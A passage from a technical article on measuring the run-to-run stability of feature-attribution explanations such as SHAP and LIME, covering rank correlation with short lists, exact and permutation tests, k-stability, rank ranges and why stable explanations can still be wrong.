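- For Euclidean distance, they divided a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, giving a third of the features most of it on average. The baseline is the typical distance between two such divisions.
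- For the rank measures, they started from one order and perturbed it twice independently. In this model, named after Colin Mallows, each additional pair out of order makes a ranking less likely by a factor q, which they set to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The baseline is the average distance between the two perturbed orders.

They then counted how often two real runs differed by more than the lowest baseline value. For Euclidean distance, this share rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But with FT-Transformer and randomly chosen background examples, the top-three set changed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

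These percentages partly reflect how strict the thresholds are. The smallest possible change to a top-three set gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the top-three figures count every change, however close the scores were. The Euclidean threshold is very lenient. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives about 0.125, while the average distance between a run with a random background and one with the full training data was 0.006 to 0.010. A borrower whose absolute scores add up to 0.06 in each run could never exceed the threshold, even if the entire total moved to a different feature. The 0% therefore means that the scores moved less than independent random divisions of 0.4 would, which is a low standard for two runs of one method.

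Changes to the top-three set could still be mostly harmless swaps between third and fourth place. To check this, Hwang and colleagues counted how often the leading feature changed for FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
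| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The leading feature was fairly stable on the two small datasets, so most of their top-three changes were in second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. Compress Then Explain, a sampling method that picks background examples that together resemble the whole training set, reduced this to 32.0%, but slightly increased the rate on the other two datasets.

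Explanations on Give Me Some Credit may be unstable because their feature scores are small and close together. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in the dataset had serious payment problems, and confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than uncertain ones. But the study averaged feature scores over many cases and did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features within each explanation, so how many of the rank changes involved nearly tied features is unclear.

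One German Credit applicant shows a clearer failure. The model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and all ten pairs of runs had different top-three sets. The number of existing credits scored about 0.004 in at least three of the five runs and 0.084 in another, and its rank varied from 11th to 2nd. That difference in score is too large to count as a near-tie. No feature reached the top three in four or more runs, whereas the median applicant had three features that did. This count is easy to report alongside ρ, and it shows which features a reader can rely on.

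Using more background examples made changes in the top three features less common. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 random examples reduced these changes from 49% to 19% of comparisons. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced them to about zero. On German Credit, they occurred in 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks even with all 790 training rows, because SHAP still had to sample subsets of the 16 features.

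One run over the 9,000 held-out borrowers, with 100 background examples and 1,024 feature subsets, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. Five runs on a random sample of a few hundred borrowers would often be enough to estimate the average ρ or the rate of top-three changes.

Hwang and colleagues also tested UCI Arrhythmia, a dataset with 278 features, with only ten nonzero scores in each explanation. Two runs shared about five of their ten nonzero features, and their top features differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons. If the 268 zeros share an average rank, two runs with five nonzero features in common have a ρ of about 0.48, regardless of how each run orders its ten nonzero features. In such sparse explanations, ρ mostly measures whether the runs give nonzero scores to the same features.

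### A stable background that changes the answer

SHAP can summarise the training data by 100 cluster centres, found with K-Means clustering, instead of sampling 100 rows. The centres hardly change with the seed, so the scores hardly change either, and ρ between runs should be high. But using the centres changes the Shapley value being estimated.

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each run with a reference explanation that used the full training set as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows and 16% with Compress Then Explain. Across all five model types, the average Euclidean distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-Means and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows, even though someone choosing a background by stability alone would have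 picked K-Means.

The figures for the tree are the most reliable, because its SHAP scores and base value added up to the same total in the sampled runs and the reference, within rounding error. This total should equal the model's output. For some neural networks it differed by up to 0.22, so the model's output may have changed between the two computations, and the background is not the only possible cause of the differences.

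### k-stability

A summary of agreement does not show which parts of the order are reliable. Conti and colleagues address this by treating each feature's score as a distribution. They run the explainer 50 times on one case, smooth each feature's 50 scores into a density curve, and compare the curves of two features, p and q, with the distance

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a distance at or above a threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9.

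It helps to translate the threshold into something more familiar. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ and their means are Δ apart, the distance is

d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires means about 2.7σ apart. If the two scores vary independently, they then come out in the wrong order in about 3% of runs. A threshold of 0.5 requires a gap of only 0.86σ, and the wrong order would appear in 27% of runs.

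When k is 3, the order within the top three features is clear, but the fourth feature may belong in third place. Since k is the largest value that passes, the fourth feature must overlap with at least one of the first three, usually the third. Every explanation gets a k of at least 1, however noisy it is, because with only one feature there is no pair to check.

A variant tests membership in the top k by comparing each feature in it with each feature outside it. For LIME explanations of a random forest on a customer-churn dataset, the top six were separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but the top four in only about 30%. A good place to cut the list is at a clear gap, which may not come after a round number such as three or five.

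Conti and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and DiCE on 50 cases from each of four datasets. DiCE searches for changed inputs that reverse the prediction. With a random forest on the heart-disease data, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 36%. The figures add up to more than 100% because ties count for both. The gap was wider on a dataset of mobile phones, at 96% and 16%. These figures compare the methods at fixed sampling settings. Larger samples would reduce the noise and raise k.

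The main drawback is having to run each case 50 times. Fewer runs gave similar separation in most tests, but five runs on the mobile-phone data made the features look more separate than they were.

The method also treats each feature's distribution separately, so it can understate or overstate how stable the order is. If two features' scores rise and fall together by 0.10 between runs, but one is always 0.02 above the other, their distributions overlap heavily although their order never changes. The distance can also be large for two features with the same average score if one varies much more than the other. With normal distributions, it reaches 0.9 when one standard deviation is about 11 times the other, even though each feature is equally likely to rank higher in any run. Conti and colleagues derive this equal-average case and acknowledge it as a limitation.

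### Testing which features come first

Goldwasser and Hooker test the order statistically, using the variation among the samples within one run instead of repeating the run. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, their test of whether the top feature is really first compares

(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁²/m₁ + s₂²/m₂)

with a cut-off from the normal distribution. Here φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two estimated scores, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the sampled changes, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of samples. For a 5% error rate, the cut-off is 1.96. If the top feature passes, the procedure compares the second feature with everything below it, and so on until a test fails. The probability of any error in the verified part of the order is at most 5%. A separate version tests whether the top K features are the right set, with K chosen in advance, and ignores the order within the set.

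The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two scores. In the example from the first section, two features have scores of 0.12 and 0.10, and the sampled changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 samples per feature, the statistic would typically be about 0.5, far below the cut-off of 1.96. Its typical value reaches the cut-off at about 1,730 samples per feature, where the test still passes only about half the time. With about 4,700, it would pass nine times out of ten. A gap of 0.01 would require four times as many samples, and no number of samples can verify an order between two features with exactly equal scores.

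On five datasets, the error rates of both versions stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 settings tested. On German Credit, with about 2,100 subsets (an ordinary sample size) and a 5% error rate allowed, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. With 20% allowed, the median applicant had only two verified positions.

Drawing more samples after a failed test and stopping as soon as one passes raises the error rate, because each attempt is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the old samples for the pair of features that failed the test and draws a larger new set, so it uses most of its computation on features that are close together and near the top. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but uses a stricter test that remains valid however many times it is repeated. With up to 50,000 samples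 and a 10% error rate, SPRT-SHAP could not reliably verify the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets, although it could verify which features were in the top five.

The tests assume that the scores are unbiased, approximately normal and independent, with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores are not independent because it uses the same samples for every feature, though its error rates stayed within the limit in these experiments. The tests also account only for the randomness included in the variance estimate, so, like ρ, they miss any error from a shared set of background examples.

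Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give every feature a range of possible ranks. Their method is for global importance, where each feature's score is an average over many explained cases and the uncertainty comes from which cases are in the sample. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, month and working day came out in different orders in two samples of 50 observations. Over 1,000 such samples, one ranking appeared 69% of the time and the other 29%.

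The method compares every pair of features in both directions with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two scores in each case and so still works when the scores rise and fall together. It then makes the tests stricter to limit the chance that any of them gives a false result. If there are n features, a feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features shown to be more important, and its worst is n minus the number shown to be less important. All these rank ranges are correct at once with 95% confidence.

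The same calculation works for reruns if each run takes the place of a case. The restaurant example then has 20 one-sided tests, each using three runs. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, only service above noise and service above location are significant at the 5% level. Food has the highest average score, but its score varies too much between runs for any of its relations to be significant with only three. With ten runs and the same averages and standard deviations, the order of every pair would be significant except food and service, and price and noise.

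| Concept | Possible ranks from three runs | Possible ranks from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1–5 | 1–2 |
| Service | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Price | 1–5 | 3–4 |
| Noise | 2–5 | 3–4 |
| Location | 2–5 | 5 |

The mean pairwise ρ could be 0.867 in both cases. The ranges for ten runs are more useful because they show that food and service rank highest and that their order is uncertain.

The ranges can be wide, especially for long lists, because they have to be right about all the features at once. Ten features need 90 one-sided tests and 100 features need 9,900, so each test has to meet a much stricter standard. When only the top few positions matter, the tests by Goldwasser and Hooker are more powerful. On German Credit, they tended to verify more positions than a method based on Holm's correction at every error rate tried.

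## Rank correlation with only a few concepts

With three concepts and no ties, Spearman's ρ has only four possible values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The smallest possible difference between two rankings is a swap of two neighbouring concepts, and this lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5. With n concepts, the same swap lowers ρ by 12/(n(n² − 1)), so the effect shrinks quickly as the list gets longer.

| Items | Possible orders | ρ after one adjacent swap | Standard deviation of ρ, random orders | Chance of ρ ≥ 0.8, random orders |
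|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1/6 = 17% |
| 4 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 4/24 = 17% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 8/120 = 6.7% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.943 | 0.45 | 21/720 = 2.9% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.988 | 0.33 | under 0.5% |

With five concepts, ρ moves in steps of 0.1. The three values in the restaurant example are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so two pairs of runs differ by one swap of adjacent concepts and the third by two. Their mean, 0.867, looks more precise than it is. A fourth run identical to run A would raise it to 0.90.

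### Agreement by chance

If each run ordered n items at random, ρ between two runs would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), so high values are common by chance in short lists. With four items, ρ is at least 0.8 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders either match the first run exactly or differ from it by one adjacent swap. With five items, the chance is 8 in 120, or one in 15. Those eight orders are the identical one, four with one adjacent swap, and three with two separate adjacent swaps.

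Averaging over several pairs of runs reduces this variation. When the orders are random, the values of ρ for different pairs are uncorrelated, even if the pairs share a run. The standard deviation of the mean over P pairs is therefore 1/√((n − 1)P). For five concepts, this standard deviation is 0.29 with three runs and 0.07 with ten.

Averaging over cases has the same effect. If a study explains each of 200 reviews twice, with independent random samples, random ordering of five concepts would give an average ρ within about 0.07 of zero 95% of the time. A study can therefore estimate a method's average stability over many reviews even with a short list of concepts, but a short list makes it hard to tell whether the explanation of one review is stable.

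### Exact probabilities

Statistical software usually reports a p-value with ρ, which is the probability of a value at least this high (or, in a two-sided test, this far from zero) if the two rankings were unrelated. The usual calculation converts ρ to

t = ρ · √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up the result in Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This is an approximation, and it is poor for very short lists. For five concepts and a ρ of 0.9, t is 3.58 and the one-sided p-value is 0.019. The exact probability is 0.042, because, as XYZ Homework's *Online Statistics Education* shows by counting, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of at least 0.9. In a two-sided test the approximation gives 0.037 and the exact value is 0.083, so the two fall on opposite sides of the conventional 5% threshold. If the two runs agree perfectly, t is infinite and the approximate p-value is 0,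 although two random orders of five concepts match one time in 120.

Many researchers compute ρ with the Python library SciPy. According to its documentation, the default p-value is accurate only for more than about 500 observations, and a permutation test is better for smaller samples. The test keeps the order from run A fixed and computes ρ between it and every possible order of run B. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as high as the observed one. For five concepts, this takes only 120 calculations. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* includes example code for the test.

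For longer lists, exact results are available in tables and software. Savicky's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, a package for the statistics language R, includes the exact distribution for up to 22 items. Maciak (2009), in *Exact null distribution for ≤25 and probability approximations for Spearman's score*, gives critical values for 11 to 25. For shorter lists, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the ρ needed for significance in a one-sided test:

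| Items | ρ needed at 5% | ρ needed at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Not possible |
| 5 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.648 |

With four concepts, two runs have a 1/24, or 4.2%, probability of agreeing perfectly by chance, so no result can be significant at the 2.5% level. A one-sided test makes sense for reruns because a reversed order is not evidence of stability.

The permutation test is exact here because its null hypothesis is that run B orders the concepts at random, regardless of their order in run A. Under that hypothesis, all n! orders are equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores.

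### A robust permutation test

The plain permutation test can give wrong results when two quantities have a true ρ of 0 but are still related, a case that Yu and Hutson (2020) consider in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*. Suppose each concept's effect keeps the same size in every run, but its sign flips at random. Concepts with large effects then always rank near the top or the bottom, so the rankings are related even though ρ averages 0. Because ρ varies more than it would between random orders, the plain test finds a significant correlation too often.

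More data does not make the t-test accurate when the quantities are related but uncorrelated. In one of Yu and Hutson's simulations of this case, the test's false-positive rate was 6.3% with 10 observations and 7.3% with 200, against a target of 5%. For independent, normally distributed data, the rate was 5.0% with only 10 observations, so SciPy's threshold of 500 is cautious for such data.

Their solution is to divide ρ by an estimate of how much it varies, and then to do the permutation test on the result. If a and b are an item's deviations from the mean rank in the two runs, the test statistic is

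ρ/s, where s² = n · Σa²b² / (Σa² · Σb²)

This kept the false-positive rate close to 5% for every distribution they tried, with samples as small as 10.

However, it works badly with only five concepts. When two runs agree perfectly, s is 1.30 and the statistic is 0.77. If the second run swaps first place with second and fourth with fifth, ρ falls to 0.8, but s also falls, to 0.89, so the statistic rises to 0.89. Seven imperfect orders give a higher statistic than perfect agreement, so perfect agreement has a p-value of 8/120, or 0.067, compared with 1/120 in the plain test. This happens because s is large when the same concepts are at the extremes in both runs, as they are when the runs agree.

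The plain test is better for reruns with only a few concepts, along with a count of sign changes if the signs might be unstable.

### Why the same noise gives a lower ρ

Short lists also have a lower average ρ for the same amount of noise. The earlier formula for normally distributed scores, (6/π) · arcsin(r/2), applies to long lists. For n items, the expected ρ is

E(ρ) = 6/(π(n + 1)) · [arcsin r + (n − 2) · arcsin(r/2)]

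This is the exact version that Xu and colleagues give, and Yu and Hutson give the same formula. It produces these values:

| Items | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Very many | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

To see where the difference comes from, note that an item's rank depends on how many other items it beats. Multiplying an item's two ranks, as ρ does, therefore combines comparisons with other items in both runs. Some of these pair a comparison in one run with the same comparison in the other, such as food against price both times. Others pair different comparisons, such as food against price in run A and food against noise in run B. The first kind is what Kendall's τ measures, and it makes up a larger part of the total in a short list. The formula is in fact a weighted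 average:

E(ρ) = [3/(n + 1)] · E(τ) + [(n − 2)/(n + 1)] · (ρ for a very long list)

With five concepts, the two weights are equal, so the expected ρ is the average of the expected τ and the long-list ρ. For r = 0.8, these are 0.59 and 0.79, which gives an expected ρ of 0.69.

The number of concepts matters when comparing studies. Suppose one study ranks five concepts and finds a ρ of 0.69, while another ranks 200 features and finds 0.79. The first method looks less stable, and a cut-off of 0.7 would reject only that one, but the noise relative to the spread of the scores may be the same in both studies.

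In the restaurant example, r is about 0.96. The long-list formula gives a ρ of 0.96, while the formula for five items gives 0.89, much closer to the observed 0.867. The expected value of 0.89 is an average over many possible sets of five concepts, so a particular set can differ from it.

### What more runs can establish

Running the explainer more often gives a better estimate of the expected ρ for the concepts in the list. It can also rule out random ordering when two runs are not enough. With three concepts, two random orders match one time in six, three orders all match one time in 36, and four all match one time in 216.

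Friedman's test, which the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937, extends this idea to runs that do not agree perfectly. It tests the hypothesis that every run orders the concepts at random, independently of the others. The statistic is R(n − 1) times Kendall's W. In terms of the mean pairwise correlation ρ̄, it is

χ² = (n − 1) · (1 + (R − 1)ρ̄)

For the restaurant example, the statistic is 4 × (1 + 2 × 0.867) = 10.9. Software often compares it with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.027. With run A's order fixed, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways to order runs B and C. Only 40 of them have a mean pairwise ρ of 0.867 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.0028. The chi-squared p-value is about ten times too high, whereas the t-distribution gave one that was too low. When there are too many combinations to list, shuffling each run's ranks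 several thousand times gives a good estimate of the exact p-value.

A small p-value only rules out completely random ordering. Suppose location always comes last and the other four concepts are in random order in every run. The expected ρ is 0.5, and with five runs the test statistic averages 12, well above the 5% cut-off of 9.5. The test would usually reject random ordering, although the method cannot tell which of the four main concepts matters most. With enough runs, a small ρ̄ also becomes significant. For example, with five concepts and 50 runs, a ρ̄ of 0.1 gives a statistic of 23.6.

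The restaurant example could have a similar explanation. Suppose food and service always take the top two places in random order, price and noise always take the next two in random order, and location is always last. Two runs then have a ρ of 1 a quarter of the time, 0.9 half the time and 0.8 a quarter of the time, averaging 0.9. The observed values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 fit this pattern well. A mean pairwise ρ of 0.867 is therefore compatible with a method that orders food and service at random.

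### What adding concepts does

More runs cannot show that other concepts would behave the same way. A thousand runs on food, service, price, noise and location would give an almost exact value of ρ for those five concepts on that review. But if we replaced location with portion size, and portion size mattered about as much as price, ρ could be much lower. To learn how a method behaves on concepts in general, we have to test it on more concepts, preferably on several different sets.

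Lengthening the list makes ρ less coarse, but, as noted earlier, adding concepts with very small effects also raises ρ. The increase can be large. Suppose a method puts five relevant concepts in completely random order in every run, so that the expected ρ is 0. Now add five trivial concepts, such as the number of commas in the review, that always score below the relevant ones. Even if the trivial concepts are also in random order among themselves, the expected ρ for all ten is

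1 − (120 + 120)/990 = 0.76

If the method gives all five trivial concepts a score of exactly zero, they share a rank and the expected ρ is 0.86. In both cases, the explanation still does not show which of the relevant concepts matters most.

Adding concepts makes sense if people want to know about them. It is best to choose the list before seeing any stability results, and to report ρ for the main concepts separately if the full list includes many that hardly matter.

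### Four steps from each task

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured repeatability on lists of four steps that the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A step's attribution score is how much the chosen action changed the model's chance of completing the task.

To measure this, Zhang restored the simulation to the moment before the step, executed an action, and let the model continue to the end. Zhang did this 16 times with the original action and 16 times with each of four alternatives. The score is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang did the whole measurement twice with independent random seeds, on four steps from each of 43 recorded attempts at a task, for a total of 172 steps and 27,520 continuations.

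The agreement between the two measurements depends heavily on how one calculates it:

| Measure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r, all 172 steps | 0.736 | 0.554 to 0.835 |
| Spearman's ρ, all 172 steps | 0.330 | 0.134 to 0.517 |
| Median ρ within an attempt, 29 of 43 attempts | 0.600 | 0.316 to 0.800 |

If the scores were normally distributed, an r of 0.736 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.72. The pooled ρ is much lower, probably for the same reason as in *Surrogate Fidelity*, where many items had almost no effect. In the 30 attempts that had originally failed, repeating the original action led to success only about 4% of the time. Many steps may therefore have had few or no successes with any action, which would leave their scores at or near zero. Even with 16 continuations per action, Zhang could show that the score differed from zero for only 3 of the 172 steps.

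More continuations helped r much more than ρ. Zhang compared smaller samples from the first measurement with the full second one:

| Continuations per action | r | Pooled ρ | Attempts with undefined ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 14 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 14 |

In a single attempt, a ρ of 0.6 is weak evidence, since random orders of four untied items reach or exceed it 5 times in 24. A median of 0.6 over 29 attempts is much stronger evidence, and its interval excludes zero. But the median leaves out the other 14 attempts, where ρ was undefined.

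### Undefined correlations

The 14 attempts have no ρ because all four steps had the same score in at least one of the two measurements, which makes the formula divide by zero. This happens mainly in short lists. If each score has an independent 50% chance of being exactly zero, all the scores in a list of four are zero 6% of the time. In a list of 20, this happens about once in a million.

No number is a good substitute for an undefined ρ. If all four steps score zero in both measurements, the scores agree perfectly, so recording a ρ of 0 would be misleading. Recording 1 would also be misleading, because the scores don't rank the steps. Leaving these attempts out, as Zhang did, restricts the result to attempts where the steps' scores differed in both measurements.

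Comparing steps two at a time makes use of all 43 attempts. Each attempt has six pairs of steps, which makes 258 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same order in both measurements | 103 |
| Opposite order | 47 |
| Tied in one measurement | 31 |
| Tied in both | 77 |

At least one of the two measurements had ties in 42% of the pairs. In the other 58%, the measurements agreed on the order 69% of the time. These percentages describe the result better than either 0.330 or 0.600.

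Partial ties also limit the values that ρ can take. Zhang compared the replay scores with a second language model's labels of −1, 0 or 1 for each step. The median ρ was 0.775 on the 13 attempts where Zhang could compute it throughout, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. If one step's label differs from the label shared by the other three, ρ with an untied ranking can only be 0.775, 0.258, −0.258 or −0.775. It is 0.775 when that step is at the correct end of the ranking, which happens by chance one time in four.

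### A cut-off of 0.90 for six sections

A fixed cut-off for ρ can be strict or lenient depending on how many items are ranked. *XU-RS* requires a median ρ of 0.90 for rankings of six prompt sections: the question, the four answer options and the final word "Answer:".

With six untied items, the highest possible values of ρ are 1, 0.943 and 0.886. A comparison therefore reaches 0.90 only if the two rankings are identical or differ by one adjacent swap. Two separate swaps are already too many. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders pass, so random rankings would rarely do so. The same cut-off means something different for other lists:

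| Items | What a ρ of at least 0.90 allows | Chance for random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identical orders only | 4.2% |
| 5 | One adjacent swap | 4.2% |
| 6 | One adjacent swap | 0.8% |
| 10 | Five separate adjacent swaps, among others | Under 0.1% |

With ten items, ρ is still 0.94 if first place swaps with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. With five items, a single swap between neighbours lowers ρ to 0.90, exactly the cut-off, so a rounding error in the software can determine whether it passes.

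Because the rule applies to the median, about half the comparisons can fall any amount below 0.90. A comparison also passes if the question and the highest-scoring option swap ranks, although a reader would probably care more about that than about a swap between the two lowest options.

Some positions may also be nearly guaranteed. *XU-RS* adds up the scores of all the tokens in a section, which tends to rank long sections higher, and medical exam questions are usually much longer than their answer options. If the question always came first and "Answer:" always came last, ρ would average 0.71 even with the four options in random order, and one comparison in six would pass. Ranking only the four options would remove this effect, but ρ would then have fewer possible values.

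*XU-RS* uses two criteria in addition to ρ. Repeated calculations must agree on the highest-scoring option at least 80% of the time, and the median difference between the sections' shares of the total score must be at most 0.02. The first criterion checks the result that a reader is most likely to use. The second checks the sizes of the scores, so a swap in rank between two sections with nearly equal scores has little effect on it.

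### Reporting each concept's spread

When there are only a few concepts, a study can report their scores directly. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) do part of this in *ConceptSMILE* for three concepts in retinal photographs: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They tested two ways of obtaining the concepts, from an image-segmentation model called MedSAM and from a vision-language model, on 40 images from four public datasets. They repeated the analysis of each unchanged image and reported the variance and standard deviation of each concept's score, but did not compute ρ.

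On one of the datasets, HRF, the standard deviations with one of their two weighting methods were:

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Blood vessels | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Optic disc | 0.004 | 0.007 |

These figures show which concepts vary most, which a single ρ would not show. The least variable concept also differed between datasets. But the results table omits the average scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the order of the concepts is stable. If the MedSAM scores for lesions and blood vessels vary independently and normally, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.012. A gap of 0.02 between their average scores would then keep them in the same order in about 95% of runs, while a gap of 0.002 would leave the order close to random.

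Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For lesions on the APTOS dataset, the MedSAM variance implies a standard deviation of 0.001, but the table gives 0.000001. Publishing the scores from every run would let readers find and correct this kind of error.

### A report for the restaurant review

All the results from the restaurant example fit in one small table:

| Concept | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean | Standard deviation | Ranks |
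|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | .42 | .40 | .30 | .373 | .064 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Service | .31 | .33 | .36 | .333 | .025 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Price | .12 | .09 | .11 | .107 | .015 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Noise | .10 | .11 | .10 | .103 | .006 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Location | .03 | .04 | .05 | .040 | .010 | 5, 5, 5 |

Five concepts make ten pairs. For each pair, we can count how many runs give the same order as the mean scores, and measure how much the gap between the two concepts varies. For neighbouring concepts the results are:

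| Order of the mean scores | Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Runs with this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food above service | .040 | .089 | 2 of 3 |
| Service above price | .227 | .032 | 3 of 3 |
| Price above noise | .003 | .021 | 2 of 3 |
| Noise above location | .063 | .012 | 3 of 3 |

The other six pairs keep their order in all three runs. The standard deviation of a gap should be calculated from the gap in each run. If the food and service scores were independent, their separate standard deviations would give 0.069 for their gap. The actual figure is 0.089, because food's score fell in run C while service's score rose.

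If the gaps are normally distributed, these estimates imply that food would score above service in about 67% of runs, and price above noise in about 56%. These percentages are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

The counts are also weak evidence with so few runs. If the order of two concepts were a coin toss, all the runs would agree 25% of the time with three runs, 3% with six and 0.2% with ten. Ten runs that all agree show, with 95% confidence, that the order holds in at least 74% of runs. Showing that it holds in at least 95% takes 59 runs that all agree. A large gap between the scores can be strong evidence with fewer runs. Service scored about 0.23 above price on average, seven times the standard deviation of that gap, so a reversal seems unlikely even though there are only three runs. With about 50 runs, k-stability is another option.

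A short report on this review could read:

Food (0.37) and service (0.33) had the highest average scores across three runs of the explainer. Price and noise scored about 0.10 each, and location scored 0.04. The order of food and service varied between runs, as did the order of price and noise. The mean pairwise ρ for the five concepts was 0.87. Three random orders would have a mean ρ at least this high 0.3% of the time.

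Printing every table is impractical when a study covers many reviews, but the same counts can be averaged across them. The most useful figures are the share of reviews where all runs rank the same concept first, and the share where all runs give the same order for each pair of concepts the study discusses. The individual scores can go in a data file.

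## Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

In all three runs on the restaurant review, food and service had the highest scores. It is tempting to conclude that they mattered most to the classifier, but that conclusion takes several steps:

1. The runs put the concepts in nearly the same order.
2. Each run is therefore close to the average that the method would give over very many runs.
3. That average shows how much each concept affected the output.

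Spearman's ρ only measures how closely the runs' rankings agree. Agreement shows that a run is close to the long-run average only if the runs have independent errors. If a script passes the same seed to every run, ρ is 1 however small the sample is. A deterministic method also gets a ρ of 1 whatever its scores mean, even if it just lists the concepts alphabetically.

The long-run average can also be wrong. To include this in the earlier signal-and-noise model, write each score as x = θ + b + e, where θ is the correct score, b is a bias that repeats in every run, and e is new noise. The expected correlation between runs is then

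r = Var(θ + b) / (Var(θ + b) + σ_e²)

so the bias counts as signal. If it is unrelated to the correct scores, it raises the agreement between runs and lowers the agreement with the truth:

| Spread of correct scores | Spread of bias | Noise | r between runs | r with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

With K-Means backgrounds, SHAP's scores were stable but moved away from the full-data reference. A coding error that swaps the names of two concepts would also repeat in every run, so rank correlation between runs would not detect it.

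Researchers disagree about what counts as a correct score. Madsen and colleagues call scores faithful if they predict, within a tolerance, how the output changes under a chosen set of interventions. They also require that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise, removing a word may mostly measure how the model reacts to a gap in the text. Shanklin and colleagues point out that opposite explanations of the same output can score best on different common tests of faithfulness. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "delicious" or "superb", and a review contains both. An explanation that names only "delicious" scores perfectly on a test that keeps only the named words, but fails a test that deletes them.

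*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) tested stability and faithfulness separately for models that predict how students will answer questions. Removing the top-ranked features affected the predictions, but this supported the SHAP ranking no more than any other reasonable ranking. Both tests used rankings averaged over many students, so they did not show that the explanation for any one student was reliable.

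### Fake-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) methods produce a heat map of the image regions that contributed to a classification. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced a deliberately useless version, Fake-CAM. For every image and model, its map is 0 at the top-left pixel and 1 everywhere else.

Fake-CAM scored almost perfectly on two common metrics, Average Drop and Average Increase. Both mask the image with the map and measure how the model's confidence changes. Fake-CAM's map masks only one corner pixel, so the confidence hardly drops.

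An explanation that gives the same pixel a score of zero in every run, and all other pixels one identical nonzero score, would pass a rerun test. If tied pixels share their average rank, ρ between any two runs is exactly 1. Without the single zero, all the pixels would tie and ρ would be undefined.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, used Fake-CAM to test an earlier stability metric, which compares explanations of similar images rather than explanations from repeated runs. The metric is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the image, so 0 is a perfect score. Fake-CAM scores 0 because its map never changes.

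Their replacement treats each explanation as a prediction of the model's output near the explained image. For an image X₀ with map s and output g(X₀), the prediction for another image X is

E(X) = g(X₀) + s · (X − X₀)

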